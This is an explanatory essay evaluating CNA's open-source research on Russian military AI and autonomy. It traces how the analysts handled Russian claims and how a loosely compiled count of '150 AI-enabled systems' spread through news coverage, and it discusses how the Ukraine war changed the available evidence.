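# CNA's Russia Studies Program as a source on Russian military AI

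## What has CNA published on Russian military AI, and how was it made?

CNA is a non-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that works largely for the US government. It runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a private body that does research for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. The Navy sponsors the center. Bendett (2021) writes in *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)* that the center also serves other US defence agencies.

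Samuel Bendett belongs to CNA's Russia Studies Program, a team that covers Russian military technology, the defence industry, crisis decision-making and influence operations. Between 2020 and 2022 the team published a newsletter, a long report and a short follow-up paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia. All of it is open-source analysis, which uses publicly available material and no classified intelligence. Few outsiders can inspect the Russian systems, so the value of the work depends heavily on how the analysts handled what Russians had published.

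CNA is easy to confuse with CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, a separate think tank in Washington. CNAS (2023) lists Bendett as an adjunct senior fellow and also gives his CNA post, so an article that quotes Bendett of CNAS alongside a CNA report may be quoting the same analyst twice.

### The newsletter, the report and what followed

The work began when the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into the US armed forces, commissioned a year-long study of AI and autonomy in Russia. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human control. The analysts started with a newsletter. The earliest issue in CNA's online archive is the fifth, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), which came out on 1 July 2020 and refers to Issues 3 and 4. At one issue every two weeks, the first would have appeared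 in early May.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) followed on 12 May 2021. Jeffrey Edmonds and Samuel Bendett wrote it with Mary Chesnut, Anya Fink, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. The report has 256 pages and seven chapters. The first chapter gives background on Russian power and hardly concerns AI. The others cover government and law, the network of organisations working on AI, education, the private sector, the military, and international cooperation. The military chapter is by far the longest, at about 75 pages, and one of the appendices lists Russian military systems with some reported link to AI or autonomy. On the project's web page, which has the same title, CNA describes its own report as the "first major piece of US research" on the subject.

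CNA called the newsletter biweekly but did not always publish it that often. Its analysts counted more than twenty issues by May 2021, yet Issue 23 of CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) is dated 8 October, so at most two issues appeared in those five months. Issue 23 also covers government decisions from as early as May and July. The absence of a Russian announcement from the summer of 2021 therefore means little. From October, a new issue appeared about every fifteen days.

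The newsletter's latest numbered issue appears to be the forty-fifth, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), published on 7 September 2022. CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), a special issue published a day later, contains three articles that Russian journals had printed since the invasion of Ukraine. The follow-up paper, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), came out the same month and presents the report's analysts looking back on their work. CNA does not seem to have announced an end to the newsletter.

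The program is still active. In September 2025 Bendett appeared on Defense One Radio (2025) as an adviser in Russia Studies at CNA to discuss drones in the Ukraine war. CNA (2025), a digest of the organization's research from July to September, has a heading for China, Russia and global security, although the first study under it is about Chinese drone swarms. Outsiders can less easily tell whether the program still writes studies of Russian AI, because some of its work may not be public. The 2021 report carries the Pentagon's marking for unlimited public release, but work that stays inside the government carries other markings.

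### From Russian news to a CNA finding

Edmonds and colleagues describe a three-stage method. They first read Russian-language material for the newsletter. They then used the newsletters to help map which ministries, state companies, universities, private firms and military bodies worked on AI and how these were connected, and to identify where they needed to do more research. Finally, they wrote the report, using a wider range of sources: laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, professional military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications.

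Issue 5 is a good example of the first stage. It has 14 items in four groups, and a longer "spotlight" on the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Each item summarises one or more Russian reports, lists them with links, and ends with a paragraph labelled "CNA Commentary", which keeps the American analyst's comments separate from the Russian reporting.

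By Issue 23, CNA had dropped the label that separated its analysts' judgements from the summaries, and the judgements appeared inside the summaries. One item in that issue covers a plan by Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, to study robots for guarding its sites. CNA gives the budget, 564,500 rubles or about $7,500, and infers from the small sum that the study was exploratory rather than real development. The inference is sensible, but readers have to notice that it is CNA's and not that of TASS, the Russian state news agency that carried the story. The source list under the item doesn't help, because it repeats the list from the previous item, about a space station, apparently through a copying error. The PDF of Issue 45 lists sources under each item, but CNA's web version omits them, so anyone who wants to trace a claim needs the PDF.

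The newsletter is a rich record of Russian technology policy, but most of it is about civilian life. Excluding the spotlights, military and security matters account for two of the 14 items in Issue 5, four of 19 in Issue 23 and four of 33 in Issue 45. Some of these items are only loosely connected with weapons. One of the two in Issue 5, for example, is about a satellite for tracking space debris.

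The evidence behind the report is uneven too, as Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge. Their chapter on government relies heavily on official documents, while the military chapter "relied more on open source Russian news reports". The military chapter's opening pages, on how Russian officers and officials think about AI, cite mostly speeches and articles in military journals such as *Military Thought*, the General Staff's professional publication, with only a few news-agency stories. These speeches and articles are first-hand evidence of what officers argue publicly. The chapter presumably relies more on news reports when it discusses particular projects and machines, and those reports are second-hand evidence of what a machine can do.

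Edmonds and colleagues warn that many of the people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand the field. A Russian general or factory director who says a product uses "artificial intelligence" may mean machine learning, ordinary automation, or nothing very specific. They also say their report is not primarily a technical review. To make up for some of this, they consulted CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence about the technological significance of various reports, but their description of the method does not specify which reports, or whether the advice changed any conclusions. The advice also did not come entirely from outside the team. Robert J. Marks, interviewing Bendett for Mind Matters News (2020), introduced him as a member of both the Russia Studies Program and that center.

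CNA's publications contain some small errors. Edmonds and colleagues date a speech by Vladimir Putin to the United Nations to 2002, though their own footnote gives the correct date, September 2020. They also call Yuri Borisov a former deputy prime minister, though a CNA newsletter describes him chairing a meeting as deputy prime minister in April 2022. Neither error affects an argument, but they suggest that dates and job titles are worth checking before reuse.

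### One claim, followed through

An item in Issue 37 of CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2 May 2022) shows how the analysts turned a Russian claim into English. An unnamed military source told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that Russia's armed forces were considering a digital catalogue of NATO equipment for their reconnaissance and strike drones. With images in visible light and infrared, a drone could recognise vehicles by itself and map enemy positions on board. Neural networks could supposedly do this even from a brief glimpse or with only part of a vehicle in view.

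CNA keeps the attribution when it reports all this, and notes that RIA Novosti gave no further technical detail and did not name the defence ministry institution that would do the work. The system would need a large set of images of NATO equipment, which Russian forces could in theory collect in Ukraine. Russian companies had discussed similar ideas before. The analysts conclude that the claim "deserves scrutiny". They say autonomous target recognition is not far-fetched, but a defence industry under sanctions may lack the time and resources to develop it.

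The analysts handled the claim carefully. They had no independent evidence and did not pretend to have any, but they added context and listed what would have to be true for the claim to hold. The headline is firmer than the text, however. It presents the Russian military's exploration of AI-enabled recognition as fact, and someone who read only the headline would not learn that the claim came from a single anonymous source.

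CNA shows the same caution with smaller claims. When the arms maker Almaz-Antey announced a light drone in August 2022 and said its content was 90 per cent Russian-made, CNA pointed out that the company had not described the other 10 per cent. But the hedging varies from item to item. Elsewhere in that issue, the analysts write that TASS "noted" the killing of 37 Ukrainian drone operators in two days. "Claimed" would have been the right verb, because the figure combines two announcements about Russia's National Guard, which was a party to the fighting. In Issue 5, the commentary on automated command systems describes AI as already helping to analyse incoming intelligence. The next sentence explains that such systems were still in development and testing, so quoting the first sentence alone would make them appear to be in use.

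### What the analysts concluded

Edmonds and colleagues found serious military interest in AI but a weak technological base. Russia's leaders and security experts broadly agreed that AI was essential to the future of the armed forces. Their priorities were managing information for commanders and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. In April 2021 the defence ministry announced that it would set up an AI department.

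Russians agreed less about how much autonomy machines should have. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of a senior military academy, argued that the move from human control to greater autonomy in military robots was inevitable. Putin said in December 2020 that AI would never replace people. Other Russian writers doubted that a machine could take over a commander's decisions, because no data existed to train it to find inventive or risky solutions. Edmonds and colleagues found no settled Russian view of where human control should end, and they suspected that beliefs about American and Chinese intentions were pushing the debate towards full autonomy.

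Russia's underlying AI sector was weak. It was short of trained specialists, many of whom left for better-paid jobs abroad. State-owned companies and federal money dominated the field, and some Russians worried that this discouraged risk-taking. Russia trailed the larger players in international rankings, though its position had improved somewhat. In their 2022 paper, the analysts again thought a Russian technological breakthrough unlikely.

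One half of this conclusion rests on better evidence than the other. Russian leaders have every reason to advertise their ambitions in AI, so their speeches are better evidence of what they want to be seen doing than of what they will pay for. Much of the evidence for weakness is more persuasive because it comes from Russians complaining about their own system. In 2020, for example, Natalia Kasperskaya, who led an industry working group on the government's digital programme, objected that constant changes to its goals would make it hard to achieve anything. CNA took her remark from a Russian report.

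Open sources also reveal little about classified work, so researchers who rely on them cannot distinguish a secret programme from one that does not exist. Edmonds and colleagues found a great deal of Russian writing on information warfare but much less on how AI figures in it. They suggest this is because the subject is highly technical and cyber operations are highly classified.

### Who paid, and what that implies

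The Pentagon paid for this work. The documentation form in Issue 5 lists JAIC and the Navy Department as sponsors, and the report, the July 2020 and October 2021 newsletters and the 2022 paper all carry the same Navy contract number. The sponsor therefore influenced the research question, since a study for JAIC was bound to examine what Russia's AI meant for its armed forces.

Sponsorship does not mean that the sponsor chose the conclusions. Edmonds and colleagues state on the title pages that the report is "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue" and does not necessarily represent the sponsor's opinion. That disclaimer is standard and proves little by itself, but the content is better evidence. If defence funding biases research, one would expect it to exaggerate the threat, and these analysts described a country with a brain drain and few prospects of catching up. A milder self-interest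 is still visible in the 2022 paper, where CNA calls it "essential to keep watching this sector", which was the program's job.

The title pages show only internal review. Ken Gause, who directed CNA's Adversary Analytics Program and was not one of the report's eight authors, approved the report. Kofman, who was one of the eight, approved the October 2021 newsletter and later the team's paper looking back on its own findings.

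The newsletters of 2020 and 2021 also carry a different disclaimer from the report, under which the opinions belong to the authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of CNA or the Navy. A writer can correctly credit a judgement in the report to CNA, but crediting CNA with a remark in one of those newsletters would present an individual analyst's opinion as the institution's, despite the disclaimer.

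## Who cites CNA, and do its caveats survive?

US defence bodies circulated the 2021 report within weeks, journalists covered it that summer, and a German academic journal reviewed it the same year. Most of them described its general findings fairly. The most widely repeated claim was a count of Russian AI systems, and the articles that repeated it left out CNA's warning that it had compiled the list loosely.

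### Copies and citations in the US government

The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a Pentagon service that collects and distributes technical information, posted a notice about the report on 25 May 2021 that repeats CNA's web summary almost word for word. The Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, reproduced the report's executive summary with some emphasis added but no comment. Another of the school's posts, *AI and Autonomy in Russia Update*, lists highlights from Issue 23 of the newsletter, including a $100 million fund for AI start-ups and compulsory AI courses at Moscow State University.

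A copied summary keeps whatever caveats it contains. Anyone who read these posts would have learned that Russia had serious problems with education and training, but nothing about CNA's list of military systems, which neither summary mentions. The posts show that people in the defence establishment could easily find CNA's work, but not that anyone used it in an argument.

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2017 CNA study of robots and swarms by Andrew Ilachinski in a footnote, for a definition of automated systems. The briefing came out in November 2020, six months before the Russia report, so it could not have cited that report. A count of CNA citations would still include the footnote. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, published its final report in March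 2021, also before the Russia report, and could have drawn only on the newsletter.

### The figure of 150

In June 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the director of JAIC, answered questions by email from *National Defense*, a defence-industry magazine. *Algorithmic Warfare* (Tadjdeh 2021) paraphrases him as saying that CNA had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development, so the term "AI-enabled" could be Groen's or the reporter's.

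CNA's executive summary contains no such total. The number almost certainly comes from the systems table in Appendix D, which has 151 rows. In the paragraph before the table, CNA explains that the threshold for inclusion "was low" and that "only the mention of AI or autonomous activity" was needed. The analysts took each system's stage of development from announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists. They give a similar warning before a table of 41 systems in the military chapter, saying that they "cast a wide net" and that many Russian reports assert that a system has "AI components" but give little or no detail.

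CNA had therefore found about 150 Russian systems that somebody had linked to AI or autonomy. That is a much weaker claim than 150 AI-enabled systems, and the table's own column on AI and autonomy shows how much weaker:

| What the column gives for each system | Rows |
|---|---|
| AI, neural networks or self-learning | 12 |
| Autonomy, but not AI | 21 |
| Automation only | 7 |
| Only a role or task, such as reconnaissance | 111 |

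About thirty of the 151 rows describe systems in full production, and only two of those mention AI. One covers the Su-57 fighter, with "AI-enabled" management of on-board information. The other covers a vertical take-off drone made by Zala, for which CNA gives no source.

When a row gives only a role, the Russian source may still have mentioned AI, because CNA required some mention of AI or autonomy for inclusion. But the table doesn't include what the mention was, and some of the entries are hard to explain. The Orlan-10, a small drone that the Russian army used widely, appears only as a tactical reconnaissance aircraft, and CNA left it out of the shorter table. A disc-shaped drone from Gubkin University is for surveying oil and gas pipelines. The table describes two underwater machines as remotely operated, which is close to the opposite of autonomous. It also lists a range of combat drones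 that the aircraft maker MiG said in 2019 it was working on, though CNA notes in the same row that MiG had never shown any of them in public.

"More than 150" is also only a rough count of separate systems, though it is accurate as a count of rows. A naval mine called Surface appears twice, and CNA says it cannot tell whether two ground robots, Paladin and Udar, are the same project. Three models of the Granat drone, however, share a single row.

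The links in the last column show where the claims came from. Sixty-five rows cite Russian state media or the defence ministry, and another 13 cite only the maker or developer, which together make up just over half the table. A further 24 cite *Izvestia*, a privately owned but pro-government newspaper, and no state outlet. Other newspapers, trade sites and blogs account for 46, and three rows have no link. The only source for the Forpost, a reconnaissance drone in full production, is a personal LiveJournal blog. State media can be right that a drone exists, and are often the only ones to report on it, but they are much less dependable on whether its software should be called AI.

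CNA made the misreading easier by titling the table "Russian systems incorporating AI or autonomy", a claim it declines to make in the introduction. The warning is on the page before the table and isn't repeated in the 25 pages of entries. A low threshold for inclusion suited the analysts' stated purpose of mapping as much Russian activity as possible. The table therefore works as a list of things to watch, but not as a count of what Russia has.

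Another of Groen's remarks suggests that he or his staff had read more than the table. He told the magazine that Russia had not led the development of the internet but had become a leader in weaponising it. The first chapter of CNA's report contains the same comparison in very similar words, after a warning to "take a measured approach" by neither dismissing Russia nor fearing that it will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. The analysts write that Russia's technology base "is not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs".

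Groen kept part of the caveat, acknowledging that Russia did not lead in commercial or academic AI research. Otherwise, he warned that the Pentagon would be gravely mistaken to stop paying attention to the threat. A large number of Russian systems helped JAIC's case for AI at home, so it had a motive to prefer the figure alone, but there is no evidence that anyone dropped the caveat deliberately.

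### How the figure spread

The magazine published its story on 20 July 2021, under a headline about Russia expanding its fleet of AI-enabled weapons. CNA had published a single snapshot, which cannot show whether a fleet is expanding. Its table also includes a system for inspecting steel and a rescue drone for burning buildings. Two days later the American Security Council Foundation, a US advocacy group, reposted the whole article, again without the caveat.

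Two of the report's authors, Jeffrey Edmonds and Samuel Bendett, spoke to the magazine. Edmonds said that Russia's leading AI companies were state-sponsored and that its private sector lacked an environment that encouraged risk-taking. Bendett said that Russia had no real equivalent of America's private technology industry. He said the Skolkovo innovation centre near Moscow, which was supposed to become a Russian Silicon Valley, had worked for some companies but "probably on the whole it didn't". The article did include CNA's main finding about Russian weakness, but much further down than the figure of 150. Neither author comments on that figure in the article, and Tadjdeh may never have asked them to.

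CNAS then listed the story on its own website because Edmonds and Bendett, who had both helped write the caveat, were adjunct fellows there. The page names them beside a short extract that includes the figure of 150 systems but not the caveat or any of the remarks about weakness.

The next versions were less careful. TurDef, a defence news site, titled its article *Pentagon Intelligence Report*, although CNA used no intelligence. It also added space and cyber platforms to the magazine's list of air, underwater, surface and ground ones. The writer had probably opened CNA's report, because the article quotes a sentence from its first chapter that is not in the magazine story, but the article does not mention the low threshold.

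*A closer look at Russia's AI-powered artillery*, in Analytics India Magazine, credits the number directly to CNA rather than to Groen. It says Russia "currently has" the systems, though it keeps the phrase about various stages of development. One of its examples of AI-driven weapons is the Msta-SM howitzer, which CNA lists only for "targeting automation". A box of key points above the article, which the magazine says AI drafted from the text, says the Russian military is developing the 150 systems "for various strategic operations". This description is even further from CNA's table, which includes pipeline surveys.

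Both later articles quote the same sentence from Groen about weaponising AI, so their figure probably comes from the *National Defense* interview. Someone checking the figure could find three publications that attribute it to CNA and conclude that it was well supported, even though all three probably go back to one email.

### A Russia "more advanced than the US realised"

A month before the magazine story, the military technology news site C4ISRNET had given the report a different slant. Eversden (2021) opened *A warning to DoD* by saying that Russia's military was more technologically advanced than the United States had realised. According to the headline, Russia was also advancing "quicker than expected" on AI.

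The 2021 report gives some support to the first claim, but on military spending and the economy rather than AI. In their opening chapter, the CNA analysts argue that outsiders underestimate Russian military spending. The American budget looks more than ten times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, but they put the ratio nearer four to one after adjusting for Russia's lower prices. They also think that people often overstate the weakness of the Russian economy. On AI, they wrote almost the opposite of the headline, saying that Russia lagged behind larger players and was making "some improvement". Their summary includes no earlier American forecast that Russia could have beaten.

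The slant seems to have come partly from the interviews. In the full text, which Air Force Times also carried, Bendett says the Russians are "trying to be flexible in ways that we don't give them credit for". That remark was about the armed forces as a whole, not the quality of their AI. Edmonds wanted the Pentagon to "eschew the older mindset" of a Russia that relied on massed artillery and tanks. Russia would still fight that way, Edmonds said, "but in a much more efficient way that's much more integrated". Edmonds was most worried about the Russian military's wish to use AI and autonomy for "information dominance", including in electronic warfare and space.

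Eversden covered the limits better than the headline suggests. Eversden reports in the third paragraph that Russian AI depended mostly on government money and that the country lacked a strong defence industrial base, and later that Russian thinkers had not settled where human control of weapons should end. Eversden also quotes CNA's finding that Russia lacked a "true combat UAV capable of striking targets" (a UAV is an uncrewed aircraft). This seems to conflict with the systems table, which lists the Orion drone as a combat platform in full production. The two statements may refer to different dates or standards, but the discrepancy is a good reason to check any production status in the table before quoting it.

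Both news stories included CNA's broad judgements about weakness, which were in the executive summary and which the authors repeated to the *National Defense* reporter. Neither story mentioned the condition attached to the systems table, which was on page 193.

### Scholars and think tanks

The academic review also leaves out caveats. Artiom Hildebrandt, of the universities of Bonn and Kiel, reviewed CNA's report in the German journal *SIRIUS* in 2021. But Hildebrandt described the evidence better than any of the journalists did, pointing out that the report relied almost entirely on openly available Russian sources and that Russian leaders do not usually reveal how far their AI systems have progressed, so the analysts had limited information.

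Even so, the review describes the listed machines as AI-supported systems and does not mention the low threshold for inclusion. It also says the analysts pointed to networked AI systems meant to replace people almost completely at every level of command. CNA had found Russians divided on that point, and someone who knew the report only from Hildebrandt would miss the disagreement.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, used CNA's work more modestly and safely. Its 2021 study of Russian military technology cites CNA as the source for a table of Russian drones. The table lists the type, flight time, speed and maker of the Kub and the Lancet, two loitering munitions (drones that circle and then dive onto a target). It makes no claim about AI in either, so CNA's caveat about AI does not matter there.

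However, the citation is less independent than it looks. Bendett is the first-named author on the study (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021, in *Advanced military technology in Russia*) and also co-wrote the CNA report. Citing one's own earlier research is normal, and the table names its source openly, but the citation cannot count as a second institution checking CNA's information.

### One analyst under several names

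The same problem recurs because Bendett holds posts at both CNA and CNAS. Mind Matters' *Samuel Bendett on AI Development in Russia* (2021) lists both affiliations, but a month later Bendett presented slides on the subject under CNA's name alone. Some publications also list him as affiliated with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a third Washington think tank.

CNA and CNAS also mix the roles. CNA's newsletter page includes a June 2020 CNAS panel discussion with Bendett among its news items. CNAS lists press coverage of CNA's report as featuring CNAS fellows. Neither institution hides the overlap, but a footnote normally gives only one affiliation.

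A writer could support a claim about Russian military AI by citing the 2021 report, the Chatham House study, the *National Defense* article and CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). The footnotes would name four organisations, but Bendett wrote or co-wrote three of the works and is quoted in the fourth. Few specialists on the subject read Russian, so some repetition is unavoidable, and Bendett's later judgements are not simply copies of earlier ones. The CNAS paper cautions that it is often hard to estimate whether Russia's defence ministry has actually used AI-enabled systems. Checking a fact, though, means identifying the Russian source behind each work, since all four may rely on the same one.

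Anya Fink and Michael Kofman, who also co-wrote the report, later moved to other organisations. Kofman went to the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, and Fink became a defence analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which writes assessments for Congress. Citations would not show any influence CNA's work had through Fink, but her move alone is not evidence that CNA's findings shaped anything the service published.

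### Reading and deciding

There is good evidence that officials read CNA's work. JAIC paid for it, JAIC's director discussed it with a journalist, and two other defence bodies reposted CNA's summaries. But none of the official uses described here comes close to showing that the work changed a decision. A budget request, military requirement or policy paper would show that if it relied on a CNA finding to choose one course over another. Groen used the report to argue for paying attention to Russia, which JAIC already had reason to want before CNA wrote it.

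*Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) is a short open-source paper from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM). None of its 25 references names CNA, although one would expect a paper on this subject to cite it. The paper cites the Russian state news agency TASS directly for a speech by Putin and otherwise relies mostly on news reports and think tanks. One reference, to a CSIS item on the drone war, gives no author, so a CNA analyst could have written the item.

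T2COM nevertheless describes a Russian AI sector that is lagging and losing its specialists, much as CNA did in 2021. Its source for that passage is an article from Radio Free Europe, the US-funded broadcaster. The paper also contains loose labelling of its own. The caption under a photograph of wrecked Russian equipment on display in Kyiv in August 2022 says that AI technology enabled "much of it", but gives a source only for the photograph.

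## What did the war do to CNA's sources?

The invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 damaged CNA's sources in two ways. Less Russian material was available to foreign analysts, and more of it was meant to win support for the war or to sell weapons. An analyst who loses access to Russian trade statistics can look for the same facts elsewhere, such as in the records of Russia's trading partners. Propaganda is a different problem, because an analyst with a hundred defence ministry videos has plenty of material but still needs independent evidence to check it against.

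### What became harder to reach

On 4 March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The radio station Echo of Moscow and the television channel TV Rain went off the air that week, and the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* suspended publication on 28 March. Official data also became harder to get. In March the government let companies under sanctions keep their purchases and suppliers out of the public procurement database, and in April the customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures. From the first day of the invasion, the defence ministry's website blocked many visitors with foreign IP addresses.

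CNA's regular supply of military news survived most of the wartime closures because it came largely from outlets that the Kremlin had no reason to close. In Issue 30 of its newsletter (24 January 2022), CNA took its military items from the Defence Ministry's website and its newspaper *Red Star*, *Izvestia*, and the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. All of these kept publishing, while the closures removed outlets that might have contradicted them.

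Foreign contact with Russian researchers also collapsed. On 21 March CNA reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had led the way in ending ties with Russian technology projects. In September CNA wrote that sanctions and withdrawals had severed most of Russia's international AI partnerships within six months. MIT and Samsung had left, Huawei had sharply cut its research cooperation, and universities had lost many foreign lecturers. A foreign colleague who has worked in a Russian laboratory can often tell whether an announced project exists. CNA worked from published material, so the loss affected it mainly by leaving fewer outsiders who could correct that material.

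Russia also planned to automate its search for forbidden statements. In September 2022 CNA summarised an *Izvestia* report on two systems that a body under Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, wanted to buy. One, Vepr, would look for "fakes" in the media and on social networks. The other, Oculus, would scan at least 200,000 images a day. A match could lead to the removal of a post or a legal case against its author. In its heading for the item, CNA refers without quotation marks to eliminating "illegal misinformation", which is how the regulator would describe the work. CNA also mistranslates Vepr, which means wild boar, as "Vapor".

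But frank admissions about civilian technology kept appearing. In July 2022 CNA reported that the head of Skoltech, a research university near Moscow, had suggested that Russia could not catch up in microelectronics. In August it reported that the telecoms company Rostelecom had stopped building several regional data centres, partly because it could not get enough imported equipment. CNA's 2021 finding that Russia was technologically weak had rested on such complaints, so the evidence for it held up better than the evidence about weapons.

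### Claims meant to persuade or sell

CNA recognised the propaganda problem within a month of the invasion. Its analysts described drone footage as a tool of public relations and compared Russia's videos of its Orion combat drone with those that had made Turkey's TB2 famous. They marked one ministry video of a strike on a Ukrainian command post "validity unverified". The next item in the same issue reported that Russia was trying to sell the Orion at an arms fair in Saudi Arabia, so footage released as war news could also advertise the drone.

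AI claims are especially useful to advertisers because viewers cannot see software. When Kalashnikov announced the KUB loitering munition in 2019, it said target coordinates could be entered by hand or acquired from the "payload targeting image". According to CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, that vague phrase led many people to assume the KUB used AI, although the phrase would also describe many munitions without advanced AI.

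Kalashnikov was still making such claims in 2026, when it presented its Rus-PE munition as AI-enabled at the same Saudi fair. The pro-Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media responded in *Russia's New Tactical KUB-10ME Drone Raises Questions* (2026) that the weapon closely resembled the Israeli Hero-90. The resemblance is a fair reason to doubt that the Rus-PE is original, but it does little to show whether its AI works.

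Individual bloggers also have things to promote. In August 2025 one Russian military blogger claimed that the optical module on the Yolka, a drone that intercepts other drones, was synchronised with AI and could detect a drone with a one-metre wingspan from as far as 700 to 1,000 metres. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, attributed the claim to the blogger in its *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025). The blogger was also arguing for deployment, urging the military to use such systems to defend its air-defence missiles.

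### The newsletter before and after the invasion

Issues 30 and 42, from January and July 2022, are a good pair to compare because both list their sources. In January, CNA filled the military section with plans and prototypes. A deputy defence minister described AI research at ERA, the ministry's technology park, and the commander of the Ground Forces discussed robots that the army was evaluating. Military engineers had designed a drone that could clamp itself to a power line and recharge while hanging upside down. (The sources under that last item belong to a different one, about a helicopter. The cover photograph's credit suggests that the story came from *Izvestia*.)

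By July, all three of CNA's military items took the war as their starting point. One covered the future of the tank after heavy losses in Ukraine, another covered the army's training in fast manoeuvre, and the third covered the robots clearing mines in Donetsk and Luhansk. Two of the seven Russian sources were Telegram channels, while none of January's sources had been. CNA explained that such channels had become "go-to sources" for news of the war. For the ministry's announcements, it cited the state broadcasters RT and TV Zvezda rather than the ministry's own website, perhaps because of the block on foreign visitors.

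The change was only partial. In August, one of CNA's four military items was about combat. The others covered a new submarine, a proposed unmanned helicopter and a bill to support ERA, all of which could have appeared before the war. CNA also paid less attention to AI in July than in January. The only neural networks in July's military section were those of Marker, a robot Russia had used as a test vehicle for years. Readers looking for news of military AI now mostly found news of drones, many of them flown by hand.

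### Wrecks, Ukrainian reports, Telegram and sanctions lists

The war also produced evidence that CNA had lacked in 2021. After four months of fighting, Bendett and Edmonds (2022) used a good deal of it in *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine*. Their footnotes cite Twitter accounts that track lost equipment, Telegram channels run by Russia's allies in Donetsk, and the Facebook page of a Ukrainian military command. One footnote about downed Russian drones includes a post from the channel of Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, whose forces were fighting for Russia.

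The war gave CNA physical evidence from captured drones, which is harder to dispute than a manufacturer's statement. Three days before the invasion, CNA had repeated without challenge the drone maker Kronstadt's statement that its products used no high-tech imports. Ukrainians who opened up the Orlan-10, made by another Russian company, found a Japanese engine and parts from a Canon camera. But wrecks are a biased sample. Bendett and Edmonds infer that the Orlan-10 was probably Russia's most numerous drone, partly from the fact that Ukraine shot it down most often. That could also mean that it flew more or was easier to hit. They also suspect that the KUB, a loitering munition, performed badly, since several had apparently crashed without exploding. They may be right, but a KUB that works destroys itself, so nearly all the intact ones are failures.

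Ukrainian technical reports are much better evidence than sales brochures, because Ukraine's military intelligence takes weapons apart and publishes lists of their components. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* relays one such list for the Klin, a loitering munition containing an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to running neural networks. The list shows that the Klin could have recognised images on board, but not which software it ran or how well the software worked.

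Ukraine has an interest in publishing these lists because Western parts in Russian weapons support its case for stricter export controls, and the article draws that conclusion. The inventory may still be accurate, but Ukraine chooses which wrecks to publicise and has good reason to withhold anything that would reveal its countermeasures. Attribution can also become less clear when others repeat the findings. In July 2025 ISW stated in its own voice that a new Russian decoy drone consisted entirely of Chinese components, and named Ukrainian military intelligence only in the next sentence.

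People who post on Telegram may want donations, influence or better equipment, and those in Russia write under the law of March 2022. They often provide their most useful evidence unintentionally. Bendett and Edmonds describe a pro-Russian channel that told volunteers exactly which drones from the Chinese maker DJI the front needed, and asked them to look for them in Europe. The writer wanted donations and may have exaggerated the need, but had no obvious reason to advertise that the army was short of its own small drones. Before the war, the Russian military had discussed using commercial quadcopters in its operations, but Bendett and Edmonds found no evidence that it was flying them in large numbers.

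Sanctions notices name institutions and give reasons for penalizing them. In September 2022, CNA reported American sanctions on the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which US authorities linked to drones, imaging systems for fighter aircraft and military space work. An analyst can use such notices to find laboratories that Russian news leaves out. But they are also accusations by a government that wants to justify a penalty, and that government is CNA's main customer.

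### AI that CNA "has not identified"

CNA says its September 2022 paper looking back on the 2021 report was meant to offer the reflections of people who had watched the field for several years, not "a sourced document". The only footnote cites CNA's earlier work. CNA writes that the war had made Russia's brain drain "exponentially" worse but gives no number, and it quotes the technology site CNews without a date or a link. Anyone who wants to check the paper has to go back through the newsletters.

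In their best-known judgement, CNA's analysts write that open-source collection "has not identified" AI or machine learning in Russian military activity in Ukraine. They add that AI is harder to find because it lacks the usual visual signs.

That second sentence greatly weakens the first as evidence that Russia was not using AI. Observers on the ground can't tell a drone that picks out a tank by itself from one whose operator does it, and video of the strike looks the same either way. Software that sorts intelligence reports in a headquarters leaves no wreckage for Ukrainian soldiers to photograph. Even when a drone is recovered intact, its memory may be damaged or encrypted.

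How much a fruitless search should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 50 per cent chance that a certain drone uses AI, and that open sources would reveal such use 20 per cent of the time. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 44 per cent. If open sources would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. CNA does not estimate how likely it was to find such use, but its remark about visual signs suggests that the chance was closer to 20 per cent than to 90.

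However, a seller's silence about a capability is some evidence that its product lacks it. CSIS points out that Kalashnikov was promoting the KUB heavily, so it would be odd for the company to have achieved autonomous targeting and left it out of its marketing. This argument works for weapons that are marketed, but much less well for software that the military writes for its own headquarters.

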